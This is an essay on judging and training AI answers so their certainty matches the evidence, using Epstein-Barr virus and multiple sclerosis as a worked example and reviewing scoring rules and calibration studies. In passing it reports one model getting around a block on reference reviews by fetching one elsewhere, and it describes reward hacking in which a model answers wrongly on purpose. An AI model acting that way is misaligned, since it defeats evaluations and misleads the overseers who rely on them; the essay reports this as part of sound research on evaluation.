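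At the first test, 35 of the 801 patients had no sign of EBV. By the last sample before their MS began, 34 had become infected. Among people without MS who were also uninfected at first, only 57% became infected. The risk of MS was 32 times as high in people who became infected as in those who stayed uninfected, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 245.

The interval is so wide because only one patient stayed uninfected. With two such patients, the estimate would have been about half as large. "EBV raises the risk of MS 32-fold" is therefore falsely precise, and "many times" is better. *Epstein–Barr Virus and Multiple Sclerosis*, a review from July 2026, states that all the initially uninfected patients caught the virus before their MS began, which leaves out the one person on whom the size of the estimate depends. That person may have caught the virus after the last sample, or the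 test or the diagnosis may have been wrong.

Early, unnoticed MS is unlikely to have made people more prone to EBV infection, because the first symptoms came a median of 7.5 years after infection, and a marker of nerve damage in the blood rose only after people had caught the virus. Confounding is also unlikely. Cytomegalovirus spreads in similar ways, so a way of life that exposed people to EBV should also have exposed them to cytomegalovirus, but people who carried cytomegalovirus had no extra risk of MS. To explain the link, an unknown factor would have to raise the risk of MS enormously and also lead to EBV infection.

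People who already had EBV at their first blood test had about 26 times the risk of multiple sclerosis of people who stayed uninfected. Horwitz, Hayes-Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Falling down the biological rabbit hole*, object that the strong association appeared only in people infected during their military service. It looks that way when people are grouped by their first blood test alone, but that grouping counts many people who caught the virus later as uninfected.

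Later evidence mostly supports a causal role. *Infectious mononucleosis is associated with an increased incidence of multiple sclerosis* (Loosen, Doege and colleagues, 2022) compared 16,058 German patients who had had glandular fever with the same number who had not. MS was nearly twice as common in the first group. This is consistent with the much larger military figure, because most of the German comparison group had presumably caught EBV without noticing.

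Some MS patients have antibodies that attach to both a protein from EBV and one in the nervous system. This suggests how EBV might cause MS, but only in some patients. In 2023, a treatment that used immune cells to attack EBV failed to improve disability in people with progressive MS. A virus could start the disease without keeping it going, so this result is only weak evidence against EBV as a cause. No trial has yet shown that preventing infection prevents MS.

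### Almost necessary, far from sufficient

More than 90% of adults carry EBV, but only about 0.1% to 0.3% of people ever get MS, according to an April 2026 review also called *Epstein–Barr Virus and Multiple Sclerosis*. This table shows 100,000 hypothetical adults, assuming that 95% are infected, 0.2% of the infected get MS, and infection multiplies the risk by 32.

| | People | People who get MS |
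|---|---|---|
| Infected with EBV | 95,000 | 190 |
| Never infected | 5,000 | Fewer than 1 |

Nearly everyone with MS has the Epstein-Barr virus (EBV), but 94,810 of the 95,000 infected people never get MS, so the virus is close to necessary but far from sufficient. If nobody had caught EBV, there would have been about 6 cases instead of 190, a fall of 97%. The exact ratio is very uncertain, but even at 4.3, the lowest value in the interval, the fall would be about 76%, which would still make EBV a major cause.

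A user who reads "32 times the risk" and then tests positive for EBV may be terrified. But almost everyone has the virus, so the average risk mostly reflects infected people, and hers is only about 5% higher.

In Rothman's terms, EBV seems to be a component of nearly every set of conditions that produces MS, while the other components vary. *Epstein-Barr virus infection* (He, Du and Wang, 2022) names a variant of an immune-system gene, HLA-DRB1\*15:01, as the strongest known genetic risk factor for MS. Smoking and obesity in adolescence probably contribute too.

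### Hedges that have gone out of date

"MS is multifactorial and its cause is unknown" was a fair summary in 2015. "Multifactorial" is still true, but "its cause is unknown" is now too weak, because it leaves out a cause that nearly every patient shares. Such wording persists. In the full title of their article, He and colleagues call EBV the leading cause of MS, but in the text they state that there is no consensus on the cause and that everyone knows the disease is multifactorial. Barnes (2022), in *Infection with Epstein Barr virus increases risk of multiple sclerosis*, likewise begins by calling the causes unclear and reports the 32-fold increase in the next sentence.

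Models are likely to repeat the old wording, because decades of text about MS predate 2022. To fix this, developers have to find the individual claims that new evidence has made outdated, because telling a model to sound more confident would also make it sound surer about paracetamol.

It is easier to notice that a hedge is out of date when it names the missing evidence. "Nobody has shown that infection comes before the disease" would have been a good hedge in 2019, and anyone who later read the military study could have seen that it no longer held. The same reader could not have told whether "The cause is not fully understood" was out of date. A model that can search should look for recent work on the specific gap the hedge describes.

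Here is an answer to "What causes multiple sclerosis?"

Epstein-Barr virus, which also causes glandular fever, is very probably a cause of multiple sclerosis (MS), and nearly everyone with MS has had it. But more than nine in ten adults have had the virus, and only about 1 to 3 people in 1,000 ever get MS, so the virus is not enough by itself. Inherited differences in the immune system make MS more likely, and smoking probably does too. Nobody yet knows exactly how the virus leads to MS or why so few infected people develop it.

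A positive test for the virus tells you almost nothing about your own risk, because nearly everyone would test positive.

This answer reflects the evidence in December 2026. If a vaccine prevented Epstein-Barr infection and MS became much rarer in vaccinated people, that would settle the virus's role. If MS stayed just as common in people who never caught the virus, this answer would be wrong.

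## Judging whether an answer's certainty fits the evidence

A writer can defend each hedge in one answer about multiple sclerosis by citing a study. But a developer checking whether a model words thousands of answers well needs a method that other people can repeat with similar results.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
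2. Record how certain the answer makes each claim sound.
3. Get a reference grade for each claim, which is a rating of its evidence by an outside body or panel.
4. Compare the two, and count matches, overclaims and underclaims.

The second step can use GRADE's standard sentences to match wording to a level of certainty. An unhedged statement counts as high certainty, "probably" as moderate, "may" as low, and "nobody knows whether" as very low. The person who records the wording shouldn't see the reference grades, and the panel should see each claim without its hedges, so that neither judgement influences the other.

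Here is an invented answer to "What causes irritable bowel syndrome?"

"Some studies suggest that a gut infection may lead to irritable bowel syndrome. Probably about one in seven people develop it after an infection. It starts because the infection makes the bowel lining leak. Stress probably makes the syndrome more common, and changes in gut bacteria may do so too. Infections cause most cases."

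The reference grades in this table are also invented, but they roughly follow the evidence described earlier.

| Claim | Certainty expressed | Reference grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection makes the syndrome more common. | Low ("some studies suggest", "may") | High | Underclaim, 2 levels |
| About one in seven people develop it after an infection. | Moderate ("probably") | Moderate | Match |
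| Infection causes it by making the bowel lining leak. | High (no hedge) | Low | Overclaim, 2 levels |
| Stress makes it more common. | Moderate ("probably") | Low | Overclaim, 1 level |
| Changes in gut bacteria make it more common. | Low ("may") | Low | Match |
| Infections cause most cases. | High (no hedge) | Very low | Overclaim, 3 levels |

The answer has two matches, three overclaims and one underclaim. Reporting these counts separately is useful because overclaims and underclaims offset each other in an average. The six claims are off by 1.33 levels on average, but that figure drops to 0.67 if the underclaim is counted as negative.

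Some sentences don't fit the table. No panel could grade "Many factors can play a role", so it should be counted separately as an empty hedge. Sentences that use "linked to" also need care, because the panel would have to grade the association instead of the causal claim.

The method also misses whatever the answer leaves out. If the answer above had never mentioned that infection makes the syndrome more common, it would have looked better, because that was its only underclaim. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, avoid this by checking for omissions as well as unsupported claims. They turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and used models to split the answers and the reviewers' conclusions into single facts. *Precision* measures how many of the answer's facts the review supports, with a penalty for any that it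 contradicts. *Recall* is the share of the reviewers' facts that the answer covers.

Two doctors labelled a sample of the facts, which took them about six minutes each. They agreed on 69% of the precision labels and 83% of the recall labels. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, so the researchers used it to label the rest.

In the main test of eight systems, between 45% and 84% of each system's answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. GPT-6.1-sol, a newer model, scored 0.41 on a combination of precision and recall, while the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95. A true fact that the review doesn't mention also lowers an answer's score, so the 0.41 doesn't mean that most of the model's facts were false.

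The labels identify facts that disagree with the review, but not whether the 
direction or the certainty is wrong. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the systems' logs and found errors of certainty, such as overstating evidence that reviewers had called "very uncertain". A developer who cares about wording needs to record certainty for each claim, as in the table.

### Why calibration doesn't catch empty hedging

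Suppose researchers eventually find out whether each of 100 causal claims is true. Fifty of the claims had good evidence, and 45 of those (90%) turn out to be true. The other 50 had weak evidence, and 15 of those (30%) turn out to be true, for a total of 60 true claims.

One model gave every claim a probability of 60%, which is like writing "may" in every sentence. It was perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the claims were true. Another model gave the well-supported claims 90% and the weak ones 30%. It was also perfectly calibrated, but far more useful, because readers could tell which claims were well supported.

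The *Brier score* distinguishes the two models. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better.

First model: (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24

Second model: (45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.15

The difference comes from resolution. For these claims, the Brier score can be broken down as follows:

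Brier score = 0.24 + miscalibration − resolution

The 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4, and depends only on how many of the claims are true. Calculating resolution means grouping the claims by the probability the model gave them, then averaging the squared gap between the share of each group that held up and the overall 60%. The first model gave every claim the same probability, so there is only one group and its resolution is zero. In each of the second model's groups, the share that held up was 30 percentage points from the overall 60%, so its resolution is 0.3², or 0.09.

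A third model, which gave the well-supported claims 100% and the weak ones 50%, overclaimed on both.

| Stated probabilities (good evidence, weak evidence) | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90%, 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 100%, 50% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.175 |

The model that overclaimed is less well calibrated than the one that always said 60%, but it has the better Brier score. Its probabilities are higher for claims with better evidence, so users can tell which claims those are. It is also easier to repair, because a developer can lower its probabilities. Adjusting the other model's probabilities would not help users identify the weak claims, since it gives every claim the same 60%.

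### Scoring ordered grades

An open question has no known outcome to check an answer against, so the answer's certainty has to be compared with a reference grade. Because grades are ordered, wording a "very low" claim as if it were "high" is a worse error than wording it as "low". A simple count of matches treats the two errors alike.

Koneru and colleagues used the *ranked probability score* for this reason in their study of climate claims. For each of the three boundaries between the four grades, they added up the probabilities the model gave to the grades below the boundary, subtracted 1 if the reference grade was also below it or 0 if it wasn't, and squared the result. The score is the sum of the three squares, and lower is better.

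Suppose the reference grade is "very low". A model that gives "low" a probability of 100% scores 1, and a model that gives "high" 100% scores 3. A model that gives each of the four grades 25% scores 0.75² + 0.5² + 0.25², or about 0.88. A sentence in an answer usually expresses only one level of certainty, so its score is usually the number of levels by which its wording differs from the reference grade. The average for the answer about irritable bowel syndrome is therefore 1.33.

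But an ordinal score can also reward empty hedging. If that answer had said "may" in all six claims, it would have had three matches instead of two, and its average score would have halved to 0.67. So a developer should also check resolution, for example by comparing the average certainty expressed for the better-supported claims with that for the others. With "very low" as 1 and "high" as 4, these averages are 2.5 and 3.25 in the original answer, so it sounded surer of the weaker claims. With "may" everywhere, both would be 2. An answer that matched every grade would average 3.5 for the better-supported claims and 1.75 for the others.

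### Where reference grades come from

Ratings from systematic reviews are the easiest to get, because reviewers have already published thousands of them. But reviewers using GRADE rate most of the evidence on causes of disease low, and two careful teams can rate the same evidence differently, as happened with processed meat. If reviewers had rated the evidence low, a test based on their ratings would count "smoking probably causes this" as an overclaim, even if specialists had no doubt that smoking was a cause.

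Combining ratings from several bodies creates further errors. Tayebi Arasteh converted the US Preventive Services Task Force's letters to a four-level scale on which both D and I became "very low". That is defensible as a rating of the claim that a service helps people. But the Task Force is confident when it gives a D, so anyone who used this scale to judge wording would wrongly mark "Studies show that it doesn't help" as an overclaim. The Task Force is also confident when it gives a C, which became "low".

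A model that can search the web may find the reference grade online. When Jung and colleagues blocked access to the Cochrane reviews, every system's score fell. DeepSeek-V4-Pro at first got around the block by using a memorised identifier to fetch a review from another database. Looking up the reviewers' conclusion helps users, but a test that allows it measures searching more than judgement.

Later results are a poor way to judge the certainty of a single answer, because a claim can prove false even when the evidence for it was strong. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 once-standard medical practices that randomised trials later overturned, and nearly all are labelled as having had strong evidence before the trial. An answer that called the evidence strong at the time would have described it correctly. These cases can't show how often strong evidence fails, because researchers selected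 them for having failed. Later results are a good way to check a grading system, because over many claims, those graded "high" should hold up more often than those graded "low".

For questions without a published rating, a developer can ask a panel of experts, but experts often disagree. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, doctors judged whether a model's reply met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient doctors could not explain the disagreement.

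The doctors disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, about the same as where there was no uncertainty. Missing information explained only a small part of the overall disagreement, but it is still a good reason to give a panel precise claims that state the population and the comparison. Given the claim "Stress causes irritable bowel syndrome", each expert has to decide what counts as stress and how much of it is meant.

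Most of the HealthBench cases had only two raters, so a disagreement left no majority. With a larger panel, a developer can keep the spread of opinions instead of forcing a single grade. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, separates cases on which doctors agree from ambiguous ones, and checks whether models' uncertainty on the ambiguous ones matches the doctors'. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, can similarly compare a model's wording with experts' grades of the evidence. If six of ten experts grade the evidence for a claim "low" and four "moderate", "may" scores 0.16, "probably" 0.36 and a flat statement 1.36. The wording that fits the majority's grade scores best, and the wording that fits the minority's scores only slightly worse.

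When a model summarises a single paper, its certainty can be judged against the paper's own results. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used eight language models to score more than 10,000 claims from machine-learning papers from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), and some of the ratings also drew on peer reviews of the paper. On 30 claims that two people also rated, agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. This is promising, but the sample was small and included no medical claims. The scale also doesn't measure underclaiming, so an understated claim would presumably score 0, the same as an accurate one.

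### What rubrics reward

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and seven themes, one of which is responding under uncertainty. Each conversation has criteria that are each worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

General criteria for judging uncertainty can reward empty hedges. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. The reply says that it can't give a diagnosis, that causes range from dehydration to infections, and that the user should see a professional. It gets full marks for hedging appropriately and for answering while recommending professional advice. The reply was right not to diagnose, but one that named the most common causes and the warning signs of a dangerous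 one would get the same marks, so the criteria don't separate useful replies from vague ones.

Criteria work better when they are written for a particular claim. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes a question about whether saffron tea treats mild depression. A reply loses 10 points for stating that the tea works as well as antidepressants. It gains 8 for explaining that the tea may support mood but isn't enough as a treatment alone, and 7 for discussing the trials while keeping their uncertainty. A reply that said only that depression is complex and everyone is different would earn no points.

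How a test combines points also matters. On those three criteria, the vague reply would score 0 out of 15 and the overclaim −10 out of 15. Under the scoring rule that Ravichandran and colleagues describe, a negative score becomes 0, so both replies would end up with the same score. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a newer version, HealthBench Professional, applies this limit only to the final average. Overclaims can therefore lower a model's average. HealthBench Professional also adjusts scores for length, which makes it harder to gain points by adding caveats.

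*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) explicitly gives generic hedges a low score. This table paraphrases two of its scales.

| Score | Expressed uncertainty | Causal claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False certainty about something ambiguous | A wrong or unsupported causal claim that distorts the conclusion |
| 2 | A generic hedge, such as "please consult a doctor" | Important unsupported assumptions, or an association mistaken for the effect of an intervention |
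| 3 | Names the source of the uncertainty | Broadly plausible, but overstated or missing an important qualification |
| 4 | Confidence in proportion to the evidence | Supported claims with their main limitations |
| 5 | Also separates established, probable, possible and unresolved points, and suggests a next step where relevant | Precise, considers other explanations where needed, and goes no further than the evidence |

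The separate scale for causes is useful, because an answer can use "probably" carefully and still confuse an association with a cause. But the uncertainty scale doesn't describe needless doubt about a settled question. A rater might give a 3 to "Nobody can rule out that vaccines cause autism, because no study is large enough," because it names a source of uncertainty. The rubric is also meant for reasoning about individual patients. It gives one score, but the answer about irritable bowel syndrome would need several. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters who use the rubric agree.

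### The trouble with counting hedges

Counting cautious words takes less work than applying any rubric. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes an automated audit that used such a count. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for topics on which GPT-4o mini stated contested claims without hedging, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation. A reply counted as unhedged if it contained no word from a list of hedges. The audit reported a topic if the evidence showed that more than 33% of replies on it were unhedged.

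The audit's main strength is its statistical method, which kept the share of false findings to about 10%. When an investigating model just reported the patterns it thought it had found, the researchers estimated that at least 40% were false, averaged over five kinds of task. A developer who asks one model to look for another's overclaims without a similar check should expect many false alarms.

The count is much weaker. "Seed oils cause inflammation, so you may want to avoid them" contains a hedge, but it applies only to the advice, not to the causal claim. "No trial has tested this" could count as unhedged, although it describes the evidence exactly. The 33% threshold also implies that a well-calibrated model hedges on at least two-thirds of contested topics, and the researchers cite no evidence for that figure. They used hedging only to demonstrate their statistical method, so these faults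 matter mostly to anyone who borrows the measure.

A list of mismatches between wording and evidence is a better automatic check. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a system that writes systematic reviews and scans its drafts for 12 such patterns. They include causal verbs for data that didn't come from a randomised trial, conclusions about people the studies didn't include, and claims of "no difference" from studies too small to find one. One example of a sentence to flag is "Smoking caused increased mortality", because it reports a cohort study. But smoking does increase mortality, and researchers established this without a randomised trial. So the patterns are useful for choosing sentences for a person to check, but not for a final score.

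Trained classifiers that score one text at a time can also miss changes in strength, so Belem and colleagues used a judge that compares two texts.

### Testing answers in pairs

A score for a single answer doesn't show why the model used that wording. A developer can find out by changing one thing in the prompt and comparing the replies.

| What differs within the pair | What the certainty should do | Result if the model always writes "may" |
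|---|---|---|
| An academic question or a request for advice, with the same evidence | Stay the same | Pass |
| Strong or weak evidence, in otherwise identical wording | Rise with the evidence | Fail |
| A neutral user or a leading one | Stay the same | Pass |

The last column shows why a developer needs all three tests. A model can be perfectly consistent because it ignores the evidence.

Okumura's business scenarios, in which models dropped their caution about causation when asked for advice, are an example of the first kind of pair. In a health version, one prompt could ask, "What does this study show about skipping breakfast and migraine?" and the other, "I get migraines. Going by this study, should I stop skipping breakfast?" The second reply may give firm advice, so the comparison should cover only the sentences about the evidence.

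For the second kind, the developer could write pairs of abstracts about an invented supplement that differ only in the study they describe. In one, researchers randomly assigned 4,000 people to take the supplement or a placebo. In the other, they questioned 40 people once. The invented name keeps the model from relying on memory, and the shared wording keeps it from guessing the strength of the evidence from the vocabulary, as the estimator in Tayebi Arasteh's study mostly did. The developer then calculates the share of pairs in which the model used firmer wording for the trial, counting ties separately. This tests resolution directly and needs no panel, because everyone would agree which study is stronger.

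Tests of how models respond to leading users need a neutral follow-up for comparison, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes such a test of six open-weight models making medical diagnoses. When the models were most certain internally, they dropped their top diagnosis in 2% of conversations with a neutral follow-up and 46% of those in which the patient disagreed. When they were least certain, they dropped it in 12.9% and 75.3%. Disagreement therefore added 44 percentage points when the models were most certain and 62 when they were least certain.

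Asking the models how confident they were would not have revealed which answers were fragile. Their confidence ratings averaged 4.9 for the diagnoses they were most certain of and 4.6 for those they were least certain of.

A test should include some users who push the model towards more certainty and some who push it towards less. If they all pushed the same way, a model that always became more cautious under pressure would look very good or very bad depending on the direction. It also helps to include users who mention a real study that the model had overlooked. The model's certainty should change in response, and never changing it would be a fault rather than a sign of reliability.

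### Asking readers what they concluded

All of these methods evaluate the text, but an answer that matches every grade can still mislead a reader. Tayebi Arasteh cites research in which models' explanations left readers more confident than the models' internal estimates justified.

In a reader test, a developer randomly assigns people to read different versions of an answer and then asks them questions with the text out of sight. Asking whether the answer was clear or trustworthy isn't enough, since a confident error can seem both. For the answer about irritable bowel syndrome, better questions would be:

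- Which of these claims has the best evidence: that infection makes the syndrome more common, that a leaky bowel lining causes it, or that stress does?
- If 100 people have a gut infection, about how many will develop the syndrome?
- What don't researchers know yet?
- What would you do differently after reading this?

If most readers chose the leaky bowel lining, the wording misled them, whatever its score.

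One group should answer the questions without reading anything, because people often already have opinions, as many probably did in the experiment on Tylenol and autism. Comparing readers with this group also directly tests for empty hedging. If people who read "Irritable bowel syndrome is complex and many factors can play a role" answer no better than people who read nothing, the reply taught them nothing that the questions could measure.

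Reader tests are slow and fairly expensive. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 150 readers per version to distinguish a version that 60% of readers understand correctly from one that 75% do. A developer can't test every answer this way, but could test a few dozen to find which of the cheaper scores best predicts what readers conclude. If the developer also uses those scores as rewards in training, repeating the reader test afterwards would show whether the answers had become clearer or only their scores had improved.

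## Training models to match wording to evidence

Scores and reader tests can show that a model overclaims, but developers usually have to train the model differently to correct this. Ordinary training tends to make a model's wording more confident. Researchers have found ways to counter this, but nearly all of these methods need questions with known answers.

### Why ordinary training favours confident wording

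In preference training, developers use raters' choices to train a *reward model* to predict which replies people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike replies that express doubt, the reward model can learn to score those replies lower, and the chatbot can learn to express less doubt.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality and another marked their errors. The cautious answers got the lowest ratings. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but when the researchers checked a sample themselves, they found fewer. The crowdworkers were worst at spotting errors in the authoritative answers. The cautious answers tended to be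 shorter, which may explain some of their low ratings.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found only a slight bias against hedging in the ratings used to train one reward model. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The reward model penalized hedging much more. On questions about capital cities, its scores averaged 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

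The same study compared models before and after preference training, which the studies of rewriting and advice did not do. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than emphatic phrases before this training and more emphatic phrases than hedges after it. This is fairly good evidence that preference training makes wording more confident, though the models are old and the versions compared may have differed in other ways.

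Newer reward models still give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with known answers and began some replies with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer also made them less likely to score it above a wrong one, which reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

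Vague answers, by contrast, can score well with reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues paired specific answers with vaguer ones that made many broad claims. Four reward models preferred the vague answers much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. Most of the questions were about language-processing research, so the result may not hold for health. If it does, a reward model could mark down "I'm not sure it's the chocolate" and reward "Many factors can play a role". That would help explain why models both overclaim and write empty hedges.

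Tests of models also encourage guessing. In most of them, a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by writing "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of that paper, reports an experiment with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and two other leading models. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, compared its two answers, and gave no answer if they conflicted. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each question included the penalty for a wrong answer,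 the procedure improved every model's score at every penalty. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right answer earns one, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. At that penalty, all four models scored below zero without the procedure, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They gave it 100 questions of each type and used the share it got right as the target confidence for every question of that type. They trained the model on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other kinds of problem. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.22, compared with 0.34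 for giving the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, it did no better than giving the same confidence every time.

The confidence labels were crude. GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so the method could assign low confidence even to 10 × 10 = 100. A model trained this way on health questions might learn to sound equally unsure about every claim in nutrition.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to write whole paragraphs and rewarded it for what a reader could predict from them:

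1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic.
2. Another model merges them into one, with wording that reflects how often each claim appeared. A claim found in 90% of the paragraphs gets a confidence of about 90%.
3. The researchers train the original model on these merged paragraphs.
4. The model writes a new paragraph. A simulated reader uses it to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question.
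5. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. A probability of 90% earns −0.11, and 30% earns −1.20.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia. Readers of its answers made much better calibrated predictions than readers of answers from a version trained only for accuracy, and their predictions were at least as accurate. This was true of human readers on trivia and of simulated readers on biomedical questions written by experts.

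The method discourages empty hedges, because a reader who learns nothing from a paragraph can only guess. But it can produce clumsy prose. Most sentences in one biography included a phrase like "I estimate with 75% confidence" or "I also think with 50% likelihood".

### Adding calibration to the reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model for an answer and a confidence, and changed the usual reward to:

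reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% confidence earns a reward of 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. Stating 100% confidence earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.2. If the reward counted only correctness, both would average 0.6, and training would not encourage the model to state its uncertainty accurately.

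When the model's stated confidence is accurate, its average reward is the square of its chance of being right, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases that reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, where 0 is perfect. The gap was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward, which is about half the starting gap.

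If the reward penalizes poor calibration too heavily, a model can score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles the penalty. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, then averages −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen on ordinary sets of questions. They prove which rewards prevent it. The formula above does, unless its penalty is given more weight.

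If a developer applied the formula to the claims in a free-text answer, a model could earn the maximum reward of 1 by writing only "Migraine is complex" with full confidence. Damani and colleagues avoided this loophole because each answer had to match a reference. To avoid it in free text, a developer would also have to reward the model for covering the claims that matter.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this kind of reward by also using the confidence the model states while it reasons, but it still compares the final answer with a known one.

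### Conflicting answers, hedges and missing evidence

Damani and colleagues' reward treats each answer as right or wrong. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, instead rewarded the model for stating a probability of error close to an estimated one. To get the estimate, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning (their *entropy*), and used a set of marked answers to convert that entropy into a probability. On trivia, the average gap between stated and actual error rates fell from 42% to 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a reward based on the Brier score. On mathematics problems that the model had not trained on, the gap was 3.2% with the entropy reward and 33% with the Brier reward.

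These methods produce numbers, but a model that states good numbers may still use hedges badly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence from how many of the model's other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence. For each hedge, they then averaged these confidence estimates over every sentence that contained it.

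For GPT-5, these averages predicted the confidence behind a new sentence to within 0.11 on the same kind of question, but only to within 0.26 on a different kind. Most models also seemed to rank their hedges consistently from one task to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. The model distinguished "probably" from no hedge much more reliably than it distinguished "probably" from "possibly". Liu and Cohan didn't try to correct this through training, but their result suggests that developers should reward the choice of words as well as any numbers.

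A model's confidence should also change when it gets more evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained models to do this with clinical cases. They made several versions of each case. One might include only the patient's history, while another added a physical examination or a scan. A fixed model diagnosed each version several times. The researchers then trained a model to predict the share of those diagnoses that were correct, before it gave any diagnosis itself.

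Calibration alone would not be enough for this, because a model that gave every version of a case the same average confidence couldn't help a doctor decide whether another test was needed. On emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, training lowered Kimi K2.6's Brier score from 0.219 to 0.105. Rescaling the original confidences without training lowered it to 0.124, so most of the improvement required no new skill. But rescaling can't change which cases get higher confidence, and training also improved how well the model's confidence separated correct diagnoses from incorrect ones, from 0.69 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

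### Open questions have no answer key

Tan and colleagues state that they assume each question has a well-defined set of correct answers, and all these training methods share that assumption. Li and colleagues could meet it because they knew each patient's final diagnosis, but nobody can write the answer key for an unsettled question such as "Does chocolate set off migraines?"

A model trained to report its own confidence faithfully can still misreport the state of the research. Suppose a model has read decades of articles that blame migraine on widening blood vessels, and it gives that explanation every time someone asks. Because its answers hardly vary, a training method based on entropy would probably teach it to sound sure, even though the cause is unsettled.

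When science has not settled a cause, a developer can instead grade the model on a question about the evidence, such as "How strong is the evidence that chocolate triggers migraines?" That question has an answer, "very weak", but the developer needs somebody to supply it.

### Published evidence grades

A developer could collect claims from systematic reviews, have the model write about each one, and reward wording that matches the reviewers' GRADE rating. This would cost little and would teach the model to use different wording for different outcomes of the same treatment.

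GRADE rates most evidence on causes low, so a model trained on its ratings might write "may" for both well-established and doubtful causes.

A model that hedged everything would also score well. In Howick and colleagues' sample of Cochrane reviews, always writing "may" would match the best rating for an intervention a third of the time and be within one level 88% of the time. To prevent this, the developer could give the model matched pairs of claims, one with strong evidence and one with weak, and reward it only when it words the better-supported claim more firmly.

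### Panels of experts

Experts can rate claims that the GRADE system doesn't cover, such as a proposed mechanism or the share of cases that a cause accounts for. They can also give the claim that smoking causes lung cancer the high rating it deserves. A model trained on their ratings could learn to say that a cause is well established but its mechanism is not.

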